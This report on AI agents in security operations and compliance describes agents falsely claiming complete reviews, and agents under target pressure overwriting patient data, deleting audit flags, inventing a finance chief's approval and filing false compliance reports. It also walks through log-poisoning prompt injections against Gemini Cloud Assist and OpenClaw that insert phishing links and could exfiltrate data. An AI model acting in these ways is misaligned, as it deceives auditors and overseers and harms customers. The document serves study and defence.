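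Most of these models are well behind the current best, but a SOC that chooses a cheap model to handle thousands of alerts a day could still get one that is just as easy to steer.

### The flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist

A similar attack worked on Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google product that helps customers manage their systems on Google's cloud and can explain log entries. *The Trifecta*, from the security company Tenable, describes how researchers sent a web request to a program in a mock victim's cloud account. They planted text in the request's user agent field, starting with characters that made the field appear to end early, so that the assistant would read the rest as an instruction.

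When the user asked the assistant to explain the log entry, its summary included the attacker's link to a phishing page. The user could see the planted text only by expanding the details of the prompt. An ordinary question about recent errors could also trigger the attack if it made the assistant look through the logs.

The attacker didn't need an account with the victim, as long as the victim had a service reachable from the internet. SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results* lists several other Google services that could be attacked the same way, including load balancers and API gateways. An attacker could have sent the text to many companies at once and waited for someone to ask Gemini about their logs.

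The assistant could reach three Google interfaces: one that lists a customer's cloud resources, one that provides monitoring data and one that recommends changes. Tenable describes a more serious attack, in which the attacker plants instructions for the assistant to look up publicly exposed resources or badly configured permissions and put the results into a link. If a user clicked the link, the results would go to the attacker. The researchers thought this should be possible, but they demonstrated only the phishing link.

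Tenable's advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, rates the flaw as medium severity. Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google said on 5 March 2025 that it had been fixed. The assistant now displays links in log summaries as plain text, so the user sees the address and can't simply click on it.

This is a sensible fix for phishing, but it deals only with the model's output. An attacker could still use the input to make a summary leave out an intrusion, which doesn't require a link.

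Kerkhofs (2026), in *Log poisoning in AI agents*, found a similar vulnerability in OpenClaw, an AI assistant that can act for its user in email, cloud services and on the user's machine. OpenClaw copied parts of incoming web requests into its logs without cleaning them, so an attacker could insert nearly 15 KB of text, or roughly 2,500 words. If OpenClaw later read those logs to diagnose a fault, the attacker's text would enter its context while it had access to the user's accounts.

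## Compliance checks: how an agent's findings become the official record

An attacker can corrupt the evidence an agent reads by planting text in a log. In compliance work, the agent's own output can become evidence, so an error by the agent can make the record false even without an attacker. If an agent wrongly records that a company tested its backups, an auditor may rely on that record months later.

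### How an agent tests a control

A control is a safeguard an organisation has committed to, such as removing a departing employee's access within a day. Companies test their controls partly to obtain reports and certificates that their customers ask for, often under ISO 27001, an international security standard, or SOC 2, an auditing scheme unrelated to security operations centres. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes how software took over some of this work. Staff used to spend more than a hundred hours per audit collecting evidence. Platforms such as Vanta and Drata now retrieve settings from cloud and login services on a schedule and match them to a list of controls.

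An agent can also read documents and judge whether they satisfy a control. It looks for the log of a trial restore for a backup test, or a manager's confirmation that everyone on a list still needs access for an access review.

Suppose a control requires every server to receive urgent patches within 14 days. The agent reads the control, requests the list of servers and the latest patch scan, compares the two and writes a short finding. It then sets the control to "passed" in the compliance register, the company's list of controls and their status. An auditor later works from the register and opens the evidence for some entries.

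An agent makes part of the compliance decision when it chooses the evidence, even though it is officially only drafting until it changes the status. If the scan covers 940 of 1,000 servers and all 940 have the patch, the agent can truthfully write that every scanned server is up to date. A manager who approves that finding passes the control even though nobody tested it on the other 60 servers.

### Missing evidence recorded as a pass

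The correct entry for those 60 servers is "not tested". Recording a pass is the same mistake as closing a security alert because a search found nothing.

The best measurement of this tendency comes from *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026), which tested 12 models on five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit in each model's context, and nothing obstructed the work. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

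The agents still left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs they explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 213 they didn't mention the gap, so more than half of all runs produced an incomplete review without a warning. Claude Fable 5 read every file more often than any other model, in 47 of 100 runs, but it falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of the other 53.

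An unread file may contain nothing important, so the researchers also planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The exact rates may not carry over, because some of the models have been succeeded by newer ones and a file review isn't quite a control test. With any model, though, a program can check which files the agent opened, as the researchers did, and block a pass if the agent skipped any.

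Complete evidence doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. *ReCon* (2026) asked eight small models to judge whether a company's policies met 93 security controls. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on controls that pass and controls that fail, so guessing scores 50%. The best model scored 75.0%, and four scored below 60%. Much stronger models exist, but a company that wants to keep its security documents on its own machines may well choose a small one. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested a multi-agent system on Germany's IT-Grundschutz security standard and also concluded that full automation "remains elusive".

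### How an agent clears a sanctions alert

Banks check their customers' names against official sanctions lists, and software raises an alert when two names look alike. Nearly all of these alerts are false. An agent compares the customer's names and date of birth with the list, then closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator, giving a written reason. For a money-laundering alert, it also gathers the customer's transactions and business details.

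An agent that gathers the facts and proposes a reason is drafting, but it starts making decisions when it can close a case without a person having to look at it.

Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested this step with 12,200 invented customers, 1,200 of whom represented people on the UK or EU sanctions lists. Some had variant spellings of their names, and half had slightly different birth dates. The written policy told the models to treat spelling variants as the same name and to ignore small date errors, such as a swapped day and month. Huyut compared three open-weight models with a fixed rule that closed an alert only if the dates conflicted. These are the results after the removal of 21 faulty test customers:

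| Method | Listed people missed, of 1,097 | Innocent customers escalated, of 1,653 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date rule | 0 | 298 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 206 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash-Next | 24 | 86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 7 |

Gemma removed almost all of the unnecessary work, mainly because it could tell similar surnames apart, which the date rule could not. But each missed person is a potential sanctions breach. If a bank had 20 listed people among its customers and a model missed each one independently at these rates, it would have a 27% to 36% chance of missing at least one.

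A larger problem is that the alert software misses some listed people, so neither an agent nor an analyst can escalate their cases. It found only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. A second search method raised this to 74%.

#### One misread rule, many cases

DeepSeek made 20 of its 21 misses on customers with small date errors, usually because it called the error a conflict, which the policy specifically prohibited. An agent that handles every alert can repeat such a mistake across the whole bank, whereas an analyst who misreads a policy mishandles only one desk's cases, and a colleague may notice. DeepSeek did not make the mistake consistently, and wrongly cleared only about 4% of the customers with small date errors. Huyut also tested a rule that ignored the policy's tolerance and escalated only exact date matches. That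 rule missed 49.1% of the listed people.

The experiment itself contained an error of this kind. The program that generated the customers gave 21 listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list. The date rule cleared them, as the policy required, but the scoring counted these as misses, which made the models look about as safe as the rule. An AI assistant had written the code and Huyut had reviewed it. The pilot had shown a 1.8% miss rate for a rule that should have missed nobody, but Huyut didn't investigate until after the main analysis. Without the 21 customers, all three models failed the safety test they had appeared to pass.

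#### A good reason with the wrong verdict

In 17 of its 24 misses, Qwen correctly rated the name and date as compatible with the listed person's but closed the alert anyway. A reviewer who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong. A simple program could catch these errors by comparing the model's assessments with its decision.

A language model continues the text it already has, so if a form asks for the verdict first, the model writes its reasons to fit that verdict. Those reasons may be fluent and refer to real records, yet have little to do with how the model reached the verdict.

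Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, tested for this by removing an important record that the model had cited and running the case again. If the model had relied on the record, it should stop citing it and adjust its reasoning or decision. They used synthetic money-laundering alerts:

| System | Suspicious alerts caught | Escalations that were suspicious | Citations to real records | Correct response to a removed record |
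|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold rule | 78% | 18% | n/a | n/a |
| Model alone | 60% | 31% | 62% | 39% |
| Model with retrieved evidence | 73% | 49% | 96% | 57% |
| The same, with "what if" checks | 75% | 53% | 98% | 76% |

Giving the model the customer's records and the bank's policies made a large difference. But even in the best system, where 98% of citations were real, the model responded incorrectly to about a quarter of the removals. An auditor who checked only whether each cited record existed would find almost nothing wrong. The simple rule still caught the largest number of suspicious alerts, but it also flagged far more false ones.

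### Results from real cases and suppliers

Synthetic alerts leave out much of the complexity of a real investigation. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) used 24 real cryptocurrency cases, in which an agent had to trace laundered money through about five million transfers from a few initial clues. With GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest recent models, an average of 80.8% of the transfers the agent submitted carried a laundering label from earlier investigations. Its searches turned up 84.7% of all the labelled transfers. The agent's list would be very useful to an investigator, but if it went straight into a case file, nearly a fifth of the entries would be unsupported.

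*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a month of live use at a financial firm. The system looked for money mules, people who move criminal money through their own accounts, and a language model explained each alert to three analysts. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, while the monthly number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts used the model's explanations to judge whether an alert was plausible, so persuasive writing may have contributed to the higher share. The 89% figure also doesn't account for mules the system missed.

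Some reported time savings are based on ratings rather than measurements. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that draft suspicious activity reports for investigators to edit. The team had first tried prompting models such as GPT-4 directly, but in complex cases the models invented transactions and conversations even when told not to add information. The new system reportedly produces drafts that are 70% complete and saves investigators about 61% of their time, but both figures come from ratings by six investigators. The 61% is an average efficiency score of 3.06 out of 5, converted to a percentage. If every investigator had given the lowest possible score, the same method would have produced a 20% saving.

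Suppliers and their customers make larger claims. *Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports the company's claim that its agents resolve up to 95% of alerts. In *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026), the Omaha bank says agents halve the time needed to research an alert. These figures measure speed and volume, not how many suspicious cases the agents wrongly closed.

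In *Reimagining Compliance With Agentic AI*, the consultants Choi, Carretero and colleagues claim that automating up to 70% of manual work can make risk detection as much as four times more accurate. They attribute this to client work and benchmarking, but don't give enough detail to check it. Padmanabhan, Dusa and Shakti (2025) favour automation, but acknowledge in *Advancing Autonomous Compliance* that as of mid-2025 there were no widely recognised statistics on how much AI reduces compliance risk.

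### Targets and pressure to finish

A compliance manager might tell an agent to have every control passed by Friday. If some controls are failing, the agent can report the failures or change the record to show that the controls passed.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated jobs where a performance target conflicted with the rules. A panel of AI judges found deliberate violations in none of Claude Opus 4.7's runs, 21.2% of GPT-5.5's and 62.8% of Grok 4.20's. Some agents deleted audit flags, and others created dummy files to satisfy a checking program. In one run, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial found only 30 of the 50 eligible patients it needed. It dismissed the test results of 25 ineligible patients as data entry errors and overwrote them. An auditor who compared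 the agent's report with the patient database would then have found no discrepancy.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, tested 12 open-weight models on office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule. When the rule was in an internal document, the agents broke it in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the software told them to keep going until they finished, and restarted them if they stopped. The agents had nearly always seen the rule before breaking it. In one run, Muse Glimmer 30B had to submit a regulatory return that lacked the finance chief's signature. It added a false note that the finance chief had approved the return by email, then submitted the return.

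The agents' reports on their own actions were unreliable. In 60 of 178 sampled violations that occurred only under this pressure, the final report contained a false claim of compliance.

This was a harsh test, because the agents could not ask anyone for approval and the only way to comply was to stop. Violation rates under pressure ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. When the user stated the rule in the instruction instead of leaving it in a document, violations under pressure fell from 43.6% to 8.5%.

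### One agent checking another

A second agent can check the first agent's findings. Suppose the first agent wrongly passes 5% of controls. A checker that independently catches 90% of those errors would reduce that to 0.5%. But if the checker is the same model and misreads the same rule, it may miss nearly all of those errors.

Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, gave two AI verifiers 24 defective evidence files about changes to a computer network. The defects were visible in the files, and included summaries presented as raw device output and outdated snapshots. Both verifiers accepted all 24 files, while a simple rule-based program rejected all 24. The researchers had written the program for exactly these kinds of defect, and the verifiers were fairly small models, so the result doesn't show that rules are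 better than AI in general. But outdated snapshots are a common problem in compliance too, because any change to a system can make earlier evidence wrong, and a program can check the dates.

A model can judge its own work well when it has enough information. Li and colleagues later asked the models to assess their own rule-breaking runs. Given the full sequence of actions, the models recognised 247 of 298 runs as unethical. A checker that receives only the finished evidence file can't see that an agent overwrote the test results earlier.

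False reports can also spread between agents. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) re-examined ten fixes that agents had announced as successful, and could not verify about 40% of the entries that concerned code. In two cases, the agent had either changed the wrong file or named the wrong one in its announcement. The sample is tiny, but errors could spread similarly in a compliance register if a false pass from one quarter were used as evidence for another pass the next quarter.

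Better records would help more than another opinion. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's own log cannot prove that the agent left nothing out. In its example, the log lists three emails, but an independent mail gateway recorded four. Approvals have the same problem, as the invented email from the finance chief shows. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes that an auditing agent should work only from records it cannot change, and that the person who signs off should look at those records instead of the agent's summary. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) proposes that each decision record should include what it does not establish. The record for the patch scan would then include the fact that 60 servers were not covered.

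### Why a false pass can last until an audit

A false pass doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a company may not learn that a backup test never happened until it needs the backup. An auditor might find out sooner, but auditors usually examine only a sample. If five of a register's 500 entries are false and the auditor opens 25 at random, there is about a 23% chance that the sample includes at least one false entry. The auditor is still unlikely to notice the problem if the evidence file contains only the agent's summary. A closed money-laundering case can be even harder to check, because its record may be only a short statement.

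The closest thing to a documented case of false automated evidence is the dispute over Delve, a start-up whose AWS product listing advertises AI agents that collect evidence and prepare companies for audits. In March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers called DeepDelver accused the company, in *Delve*, of fabricating evidence of board meetings and tests and of writing auditors' conclusions for firms that simply signed them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that, according to the group's investigation of leaked files, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

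Delve disputes the accusations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain a lot of identical wording, but not another allegation, described in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, that the reports contained finished test results before customers had submitted any evidence. If the allegations are true, Delve produced false records deliberately, not through an agent's mistake. But an agent's mistake would have been just as hard for the customers' clients to detect, because they received a signed report and had little reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

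## Filings, notices and account restrictions: actions with legal effect

If a company's compliance register wrongly marks a requirement as met, the company can correct the entry, as long as it finds the mistake before anyone relies on it. It has much less control once an agent has sent a report to the authorities, published a disclosure to investors or stopped a customer's payments, because people outside the company may act on the mistake at once. Doing nothing can have legal effects too. If an agent wrongly decides that no report is necessary, the company may miss a deadline without knowing it had one.

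### Suspicious activity reports

A suspicious activity report gives the authorities a customer's name and the bank's reasons for suspicion. The customer doesn't learn about the report, so an innocent customer has no chance to explain.

If an agent wrongly closes a case, the 30-day US period for filing a suspicious activity report doesn't start. US rules let each bank choose who approves a report, but management must promptly tell the board about the reports the bank files. In the UK, employees pass their suspicions to a nominated officer, who decides whether to report them.

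A bank that is unsure whether a transaction is suspicious has good reason to report it. US law protects the bank from customers' lawsuits over its reports, while failing to report can be very expensive. In 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion because failures in its anti-money-laundering controls had left many suspicious transactions unreported. The work of writing each report currently discourages banks from filing on every weak suspicion. If agents remove most of that work, the authorities could receive far more weak reports. US firms already filed about 4.6 million reports in the 2023 financial year.

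*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes manual drafting of reports as slow and inconsistent, leading to late filings and uneven quality. The system by Naik and colleagues divides the drafting among agents that plan the report, identify the type of crime and gather outside information, and another agent checks the result. Investigators still edit the drafts, so the system isn't evidence that banks let agents file reports by themselves.

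A draft can also contain a false statement that nobody intended. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes an anti-money-laundering system that writes parts of these reports from two kinds of explanation. One kind identifies the payments behind an alert, while the other gives only an overall indicator, such as a customer's total turnover. The system used the same template for both, so explanations with only an indicator produced the sentence "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)". The developers fixed this by making the text state that an indicator alone does not identify any conduct to report. The zero made the mistake easy to notice, but a language model might have written a smoother sentence about "related payments" that a reviewer would be less likely to question.

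### Freezing or closing an account

A bank may restrict an account because the law requires it or its contract with the customer allows it. If a customer is on the US sanctions list, for example, a US bank must block the money and report the block to the Treasury within ten business days. A mistaken match to the list can therefore leave an innocent person without access to their savings.

Filing a suspicious activity report does not oblige a US bank to close the account. The police sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open so they can watch where the money goes. An agent that automatically closed every reported account could spoil such an investigation, and customers might work out that they had been reported.

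In the UK, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for permission to proceed. The agency has seven working days to refuse, and a refusal can hold up the payment for another 31 days. The bank usually can't explain the delay. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million over losses they blamed on such delays in 2006 and 2007. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2012, but the bank first had to prove at trial that its staff had genuinely been suspicious. It's unclear how a bank would prove this if an AI agent had stopped the payments and no employee had looked at them.

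A bank can restore access to a wrongly frozen account in a minute, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment. Waiting can be just as harmful if a thief is emptying the account, since the bank may never recover the money. Holding one payment for an hour is often a better first step than freezing the whole account. EU data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and closing an account could well have such effects.

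#### Telling the customer

Suppose a bank freezes an account after filing a suspicious activity report, and the customer asks the bank's chat agent why the card has stopped working. The agent finds the investigator's note and replies that the account is under review because of a report to the authorities. This answer is honest and relevant, but it breaks the ban on disclosing the report. In the US, an unlawful disclosure can lead to criminal penalties.

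Telling the agent never to mention these reports may not be enough. If it answers most customers normally but tells the reported customer that it "cannot discuss regulatory reports", the refusal reveals that a report exists. An agent that knows about a report might also change its tone or ask unusually pointed questions. It is safer to keep the existence of the report out of the chat agent's context and use the same wording for every frozen account.

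The bank can still ask about the transactions. US rules protect the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but they don't make the underlying deposits secret. Asking where some cash came from may be routine, but not if the bank adds "before we decide whether to report this".

### Deadlines for reporting an incident

A single intrusion can create several reporting duties, and their deadlines start at different moments:

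| Law | Who must report | What starts the deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | An organisation responsible for personal data | Becoming aware of a breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| NIS2, the EU's network security law | Operators of essential and important services | Becoming aware of a significant incident | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after that |
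| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law | Financial firms | Classifying an incident as major | 4 hours, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident |
| US securities rules | Companies listed in the US that file Form 8-K | Deciding that an incident is material | 4 business days |

Under *Art. 33 GDPR* (GDPR.eu), an organisation need not notify the regulator of a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If it notifies late, it must give reasons. *Notification of data breaches*, from the Greek data protection authority (HDPA), lists what a notice must cover, including the people affected, the cause and the measures taken. The organisation can supply details in stages. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't report.

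EU guidance treats an organisation as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. The law firm Wyrick Robbins warns in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* that organisations probably can't gain time by finishing a full risk assessment first. In 2021, the Dutch regulator announced a €475,000 fine against Booking.com for reporting a breach 22 days late.

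Under the text of NIS2 on EUR-Lex, the early warning due within 24 hours only has to indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. Notifying does not by itself increase the organisation's liability. Deciding whether an incident is "significant" is harder, because the definition includes incidents that could have caused severe disruption but didn't. For digital infrastructure firms, Advisera's *Commission Implementing Regulation that supports NIS 2 directive* gives one threshold as a direct loss of €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. An agent therefore has to estimate potential losses as well as actual ones.

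Banks generally report under DORA instead of NIS2. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) also requires an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice and a final one within a month of the latest intermediate report. The first notice must describe the incident and explain why the firm classified it as major. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) requires complete and accurate information, but lets the firm give estimates in its first two reports when it lacks exact figures. The form has fields for two contact people but none for a manager's signature.

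Form 8-K differs because it is public. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident, and its actual or likely impact. "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider the incident important. An authorised person signs the form for the company. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalises companies that play down what happened. In 2024, it fined Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when the company knew of two intrusions.

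#### What has changed in 2026

The GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach is still 72 hours, but it may soon change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. According to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*, it would extend the deadline to 96 hours and limit the reporting duty to breaches that pose a high risk. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that the EU's data protection authorities supported both changes.

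The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced its position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations can begin only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (2026). The Commission wanted companies to send all their reports through one EU portal. The Council prefers a national entry point in each country, with an information point at EU level, according to the Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The law firm Alston & Bird says the proposed portal would not change the deadlines in other EU laws.

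In April, five trade associations urged the SEC to rescind or narrow the US rule, as Gharia reports in *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (2026). Companies were still filing under the rule in June.

An agent that calculates deadlines must use current law. If it searches the web for the GDPR deadline, it will find many pages about 96 hours, and a company that relied on them instead of the current 72-hour limit could report a day late.

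### One intrusion and two wrong labels

Suppose a US-listed banking group owns a bank in Ireland. The group's SOC uses an agent to investigate intrusions and label them "minor" or "major". A compliance agent checks for reporting deadlines only if the label is "major".

At 9:20 on a Saturday morning, the SOC agent finds that a thief has used a contractor's password to open a folder of loan applications. It disables the account. Only one server was involved and every service is still running, so the agent labels the incident "minor". That label is reasonable on the SOC's scale, which measures how far an attack has spread and what it has disrupted.

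Under DORA, the incident is almost certainly major. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) requires a major incident to affect critical services, and a successful malicious intrusion counts as doing so. If the intruder's access may also result in data losses, the incident is major, however few machines or customers it involves. Otherwise, it must meet at least two other thresholds to be major, such as affecting more than 10% of a service's clients, taking a critical service down for more than two hours, or costing more than €100,000.

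#### "Minor": a missed notice

If the SOC agent had correctly classified the intrusion under DORA at 10:00, the bank would have had until 14:00 to send its first notice. Some smaller financial firms can wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't. Under GDPR, the bank would have had until 9:20 on Tuesday to notify the data protection regulator.

The compliance agent reads "minor" and does nothing. Both agents have followed their instructions, and neither has an unfinished task that would alert anyone.

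Two weeks later, the loan applications turn up for sale, and an analyst changes the label to "major". DORA gives the bank four hours from this classification to send its first notice, so the wrong label has postponed that deadline. The supervisor will still see the two-week gap, because the notice must include the times of detection and classification. The wrong label did not postpone the GDPR deadline, and the notice to the data protection regulator is about 11 days late. The applicants have lost two weeks in which they could have watched for fraud.

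The bank might argue that it became aware of the breach only when the analyst looked at it. None of the three EU laws settles whether an organisation becomes aware when its agent finds the evidence or when a person reads the finding. But the argument seems weak, because under EU guidance, organisations should have measures to establish quickly whether a breach has happened, and this bank's agent had done so within minutes. A cautious company would count the notification deadline from the agent's finding.

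Errors can also add up from one agent to the next. If the SOC agent wrongly labels 5% of reportable incidents "minor", and the compliance agent misses the notices for 5% of the rest, the company misses nearly 10% of its notices (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). Improving the compliance agent can reduce only its own errors, because it never examines incidents labelled "minor".

#### "Major": a needless disclosure

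On another Saturday, engineers copy 300,000 customer records to a new storage system. The SOC agent wrongly classifies the transfer as theft and labels it "major". The compliance agent sends a notice to the Irish bank's supervisor within the hour.

Wrongly reporting an incident as major under DORA is fairly easy to correct. The reporting form has an option for reclassifying a major incident as non-major if it never met the criteria. The public need not find out, though the supervisor may have spent time on a false alarm and will probably ask questions.

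Suppose the compliance agent also treats "major" as "material" and files a Form 8-K for the parent company. Investors read that someone has stolen 300,000 customer records. The share price falls, journalists call, and customers start moving their money. The company can file an amendment on Monday, but the first filing stays in the SEC's public database, and people who sold their shares on the news can't undo the sale. The filing wasn't due until Thursday, four business days after Saturday's decision, and an engineer could have explained the transfer in five minutes.

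If the SOC agent had also isolated the payment server for three hours, its response to the false alarm could have caused an outage that the bank had to report. With a critical service down for more than two hours and more than 10% of the bank's clients unable to pay, the outage could meet DORA's test for a major incident even without an attacker.

#### Sending facts instead of a label

Both failures happen because one word is used for several judgments. The SOC needs to know how urgently to respond, while the legal tests concern critical services under DORA, risks to individuals under GDPR and importance to investors under US securities law. The SOC agent could instead pass on the facts, such as which data the intruder could reach and how long each service was down. The compliance agent could then apply each legal test separately, and repeat the tests whenever the facts changed. An ordinary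 program can check the numerical thresholds, but materiality needs more judgment because the same stolen file could be trivial for one company and disastrous for another.

Companies already disclose incidents without declaring them material. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) reports that 41 companies disclosed incidents on Form 8-K in the period it covers after April 2024. Only 15 used Item 1.05, which is for material incidents, and the other 26 used Item 8.01, which is voluntary. If a company discloses an incident voluntarily and later decides that it is material, it must file again within four business days, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC director of corporate finance issues guidance on disclosure of cybersecurity*. An agent that picked the wrong item would therefore misstate the incident's importance to investors, even if the rest of the filing was accurate.

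### Fast notices and lasting records

The case for automation is strongest for the first notice to a regulator. Four hours is very little time on a Saturday, when the same few people may be trying to stop the attack. An agent can work out which laws apply, fill in the known facts and track each deadline. The forms are also getting easier for software to complete. In June, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a common template for breach notices and put it out for consultation. The EDPB's *Template for personal data breach notification* (2026) is designed for online tools and offers predefined answers. This leaves an agent less room to invent details, but it can still select a wrong answer, which would look as official as a correct one.

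Regulators also expect early notices to be incomplete. GDPR allows firms to provide information in stages, and DORA allows estimates, so a prompt notice with acknowledged gaps is usually better than a more complete one that arrives late. The agent must make clear what is unknown or estimated. If it enters an estimate of 2,000 affected people as a confirmed figure, the notice is inaccurate even if the estimate later proves correct. DORA's intermediate report form has a field where the firm indicates whether its figures are actual or estimated.

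Public disclosures need more caution, because even careful companies have to revise them. *Cybersecurity Incidents*, from the data company sec-api.io, describes a filing that River Financial Corp made on 25 June 2026 and amended three times over the next five weeks. Such amendments are normal when facts are still emerging, but investors may already have traded on the first version. The four-day filing period leaves time for a person to check an agent's draft, so letting the agent publish by itself would gain little.

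A company that can't finish a DORA notice in time can tell the supervisor before the deadline that the notice will be late and explain why, instead of sending guesses or staying silent. An agent could draft this short message as soon as it finds that it can't establish the facts. If the company wants an outside supplier to submit its DORA reports, it must give the supervisor the supplier's name and contact details before the first report. If the supplier's agent filed before the company had done this, the supervisor might not know whether the report was genuine.

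## Human approval: what reviewers catch and miss

Companies often have a person approve an agent's filing, verdict or containment action before it takes effect, sometimes because the law requires it. This review catches mistakes only if the reviewer can see the evidence, has time to read it, and can disagree without repercussions.

### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's verdict when their own check would have contradicted it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by isolating a healthy server because an agent recommended it. They make an error of omission when they overlook a problem that the machine did not flag.

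An approval request can leave out the fact that makes an action wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Planted text leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

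Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log in time order | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
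| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

More evidence clearly helped, though reviewers needed about twice as long to read it. The difference between the last two screens could be chance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests, and they knew to be suspicious because half the requests were unsafe. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month would probably do worse.

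Reviewers also get tired of being asked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, some to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), about software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than trust. A SOC therefore can't assume that an agent's requests were good just because its analysts approved 99% of them.

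Rejecting an agent's suggestion has to be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when a correction took extra effort. If an analyst can approve a dismissal with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, many wrong dismissals will be approved. A refusal also has to stop the agent from continuing another way. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

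People asked to approve an AI agent's actions can let overreaching ones through. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that sometimes did more than its user had requested. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in that group, a person had approved 133.

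### Microsoft's phishing trial

Professional analysts might be expected to do better than volunteers. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 of them on emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent in the trial, but the analysts came from outside the company. Each judged 25 emails, and Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

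- The control group, with 52 analysts, saw the emails in random order and no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group, with 56, saw the emails that the agent called malicious first. They also saw each verdict, a short reason for it, and figures on how often such verdicts were right.
- The "blind" group, with 59, saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

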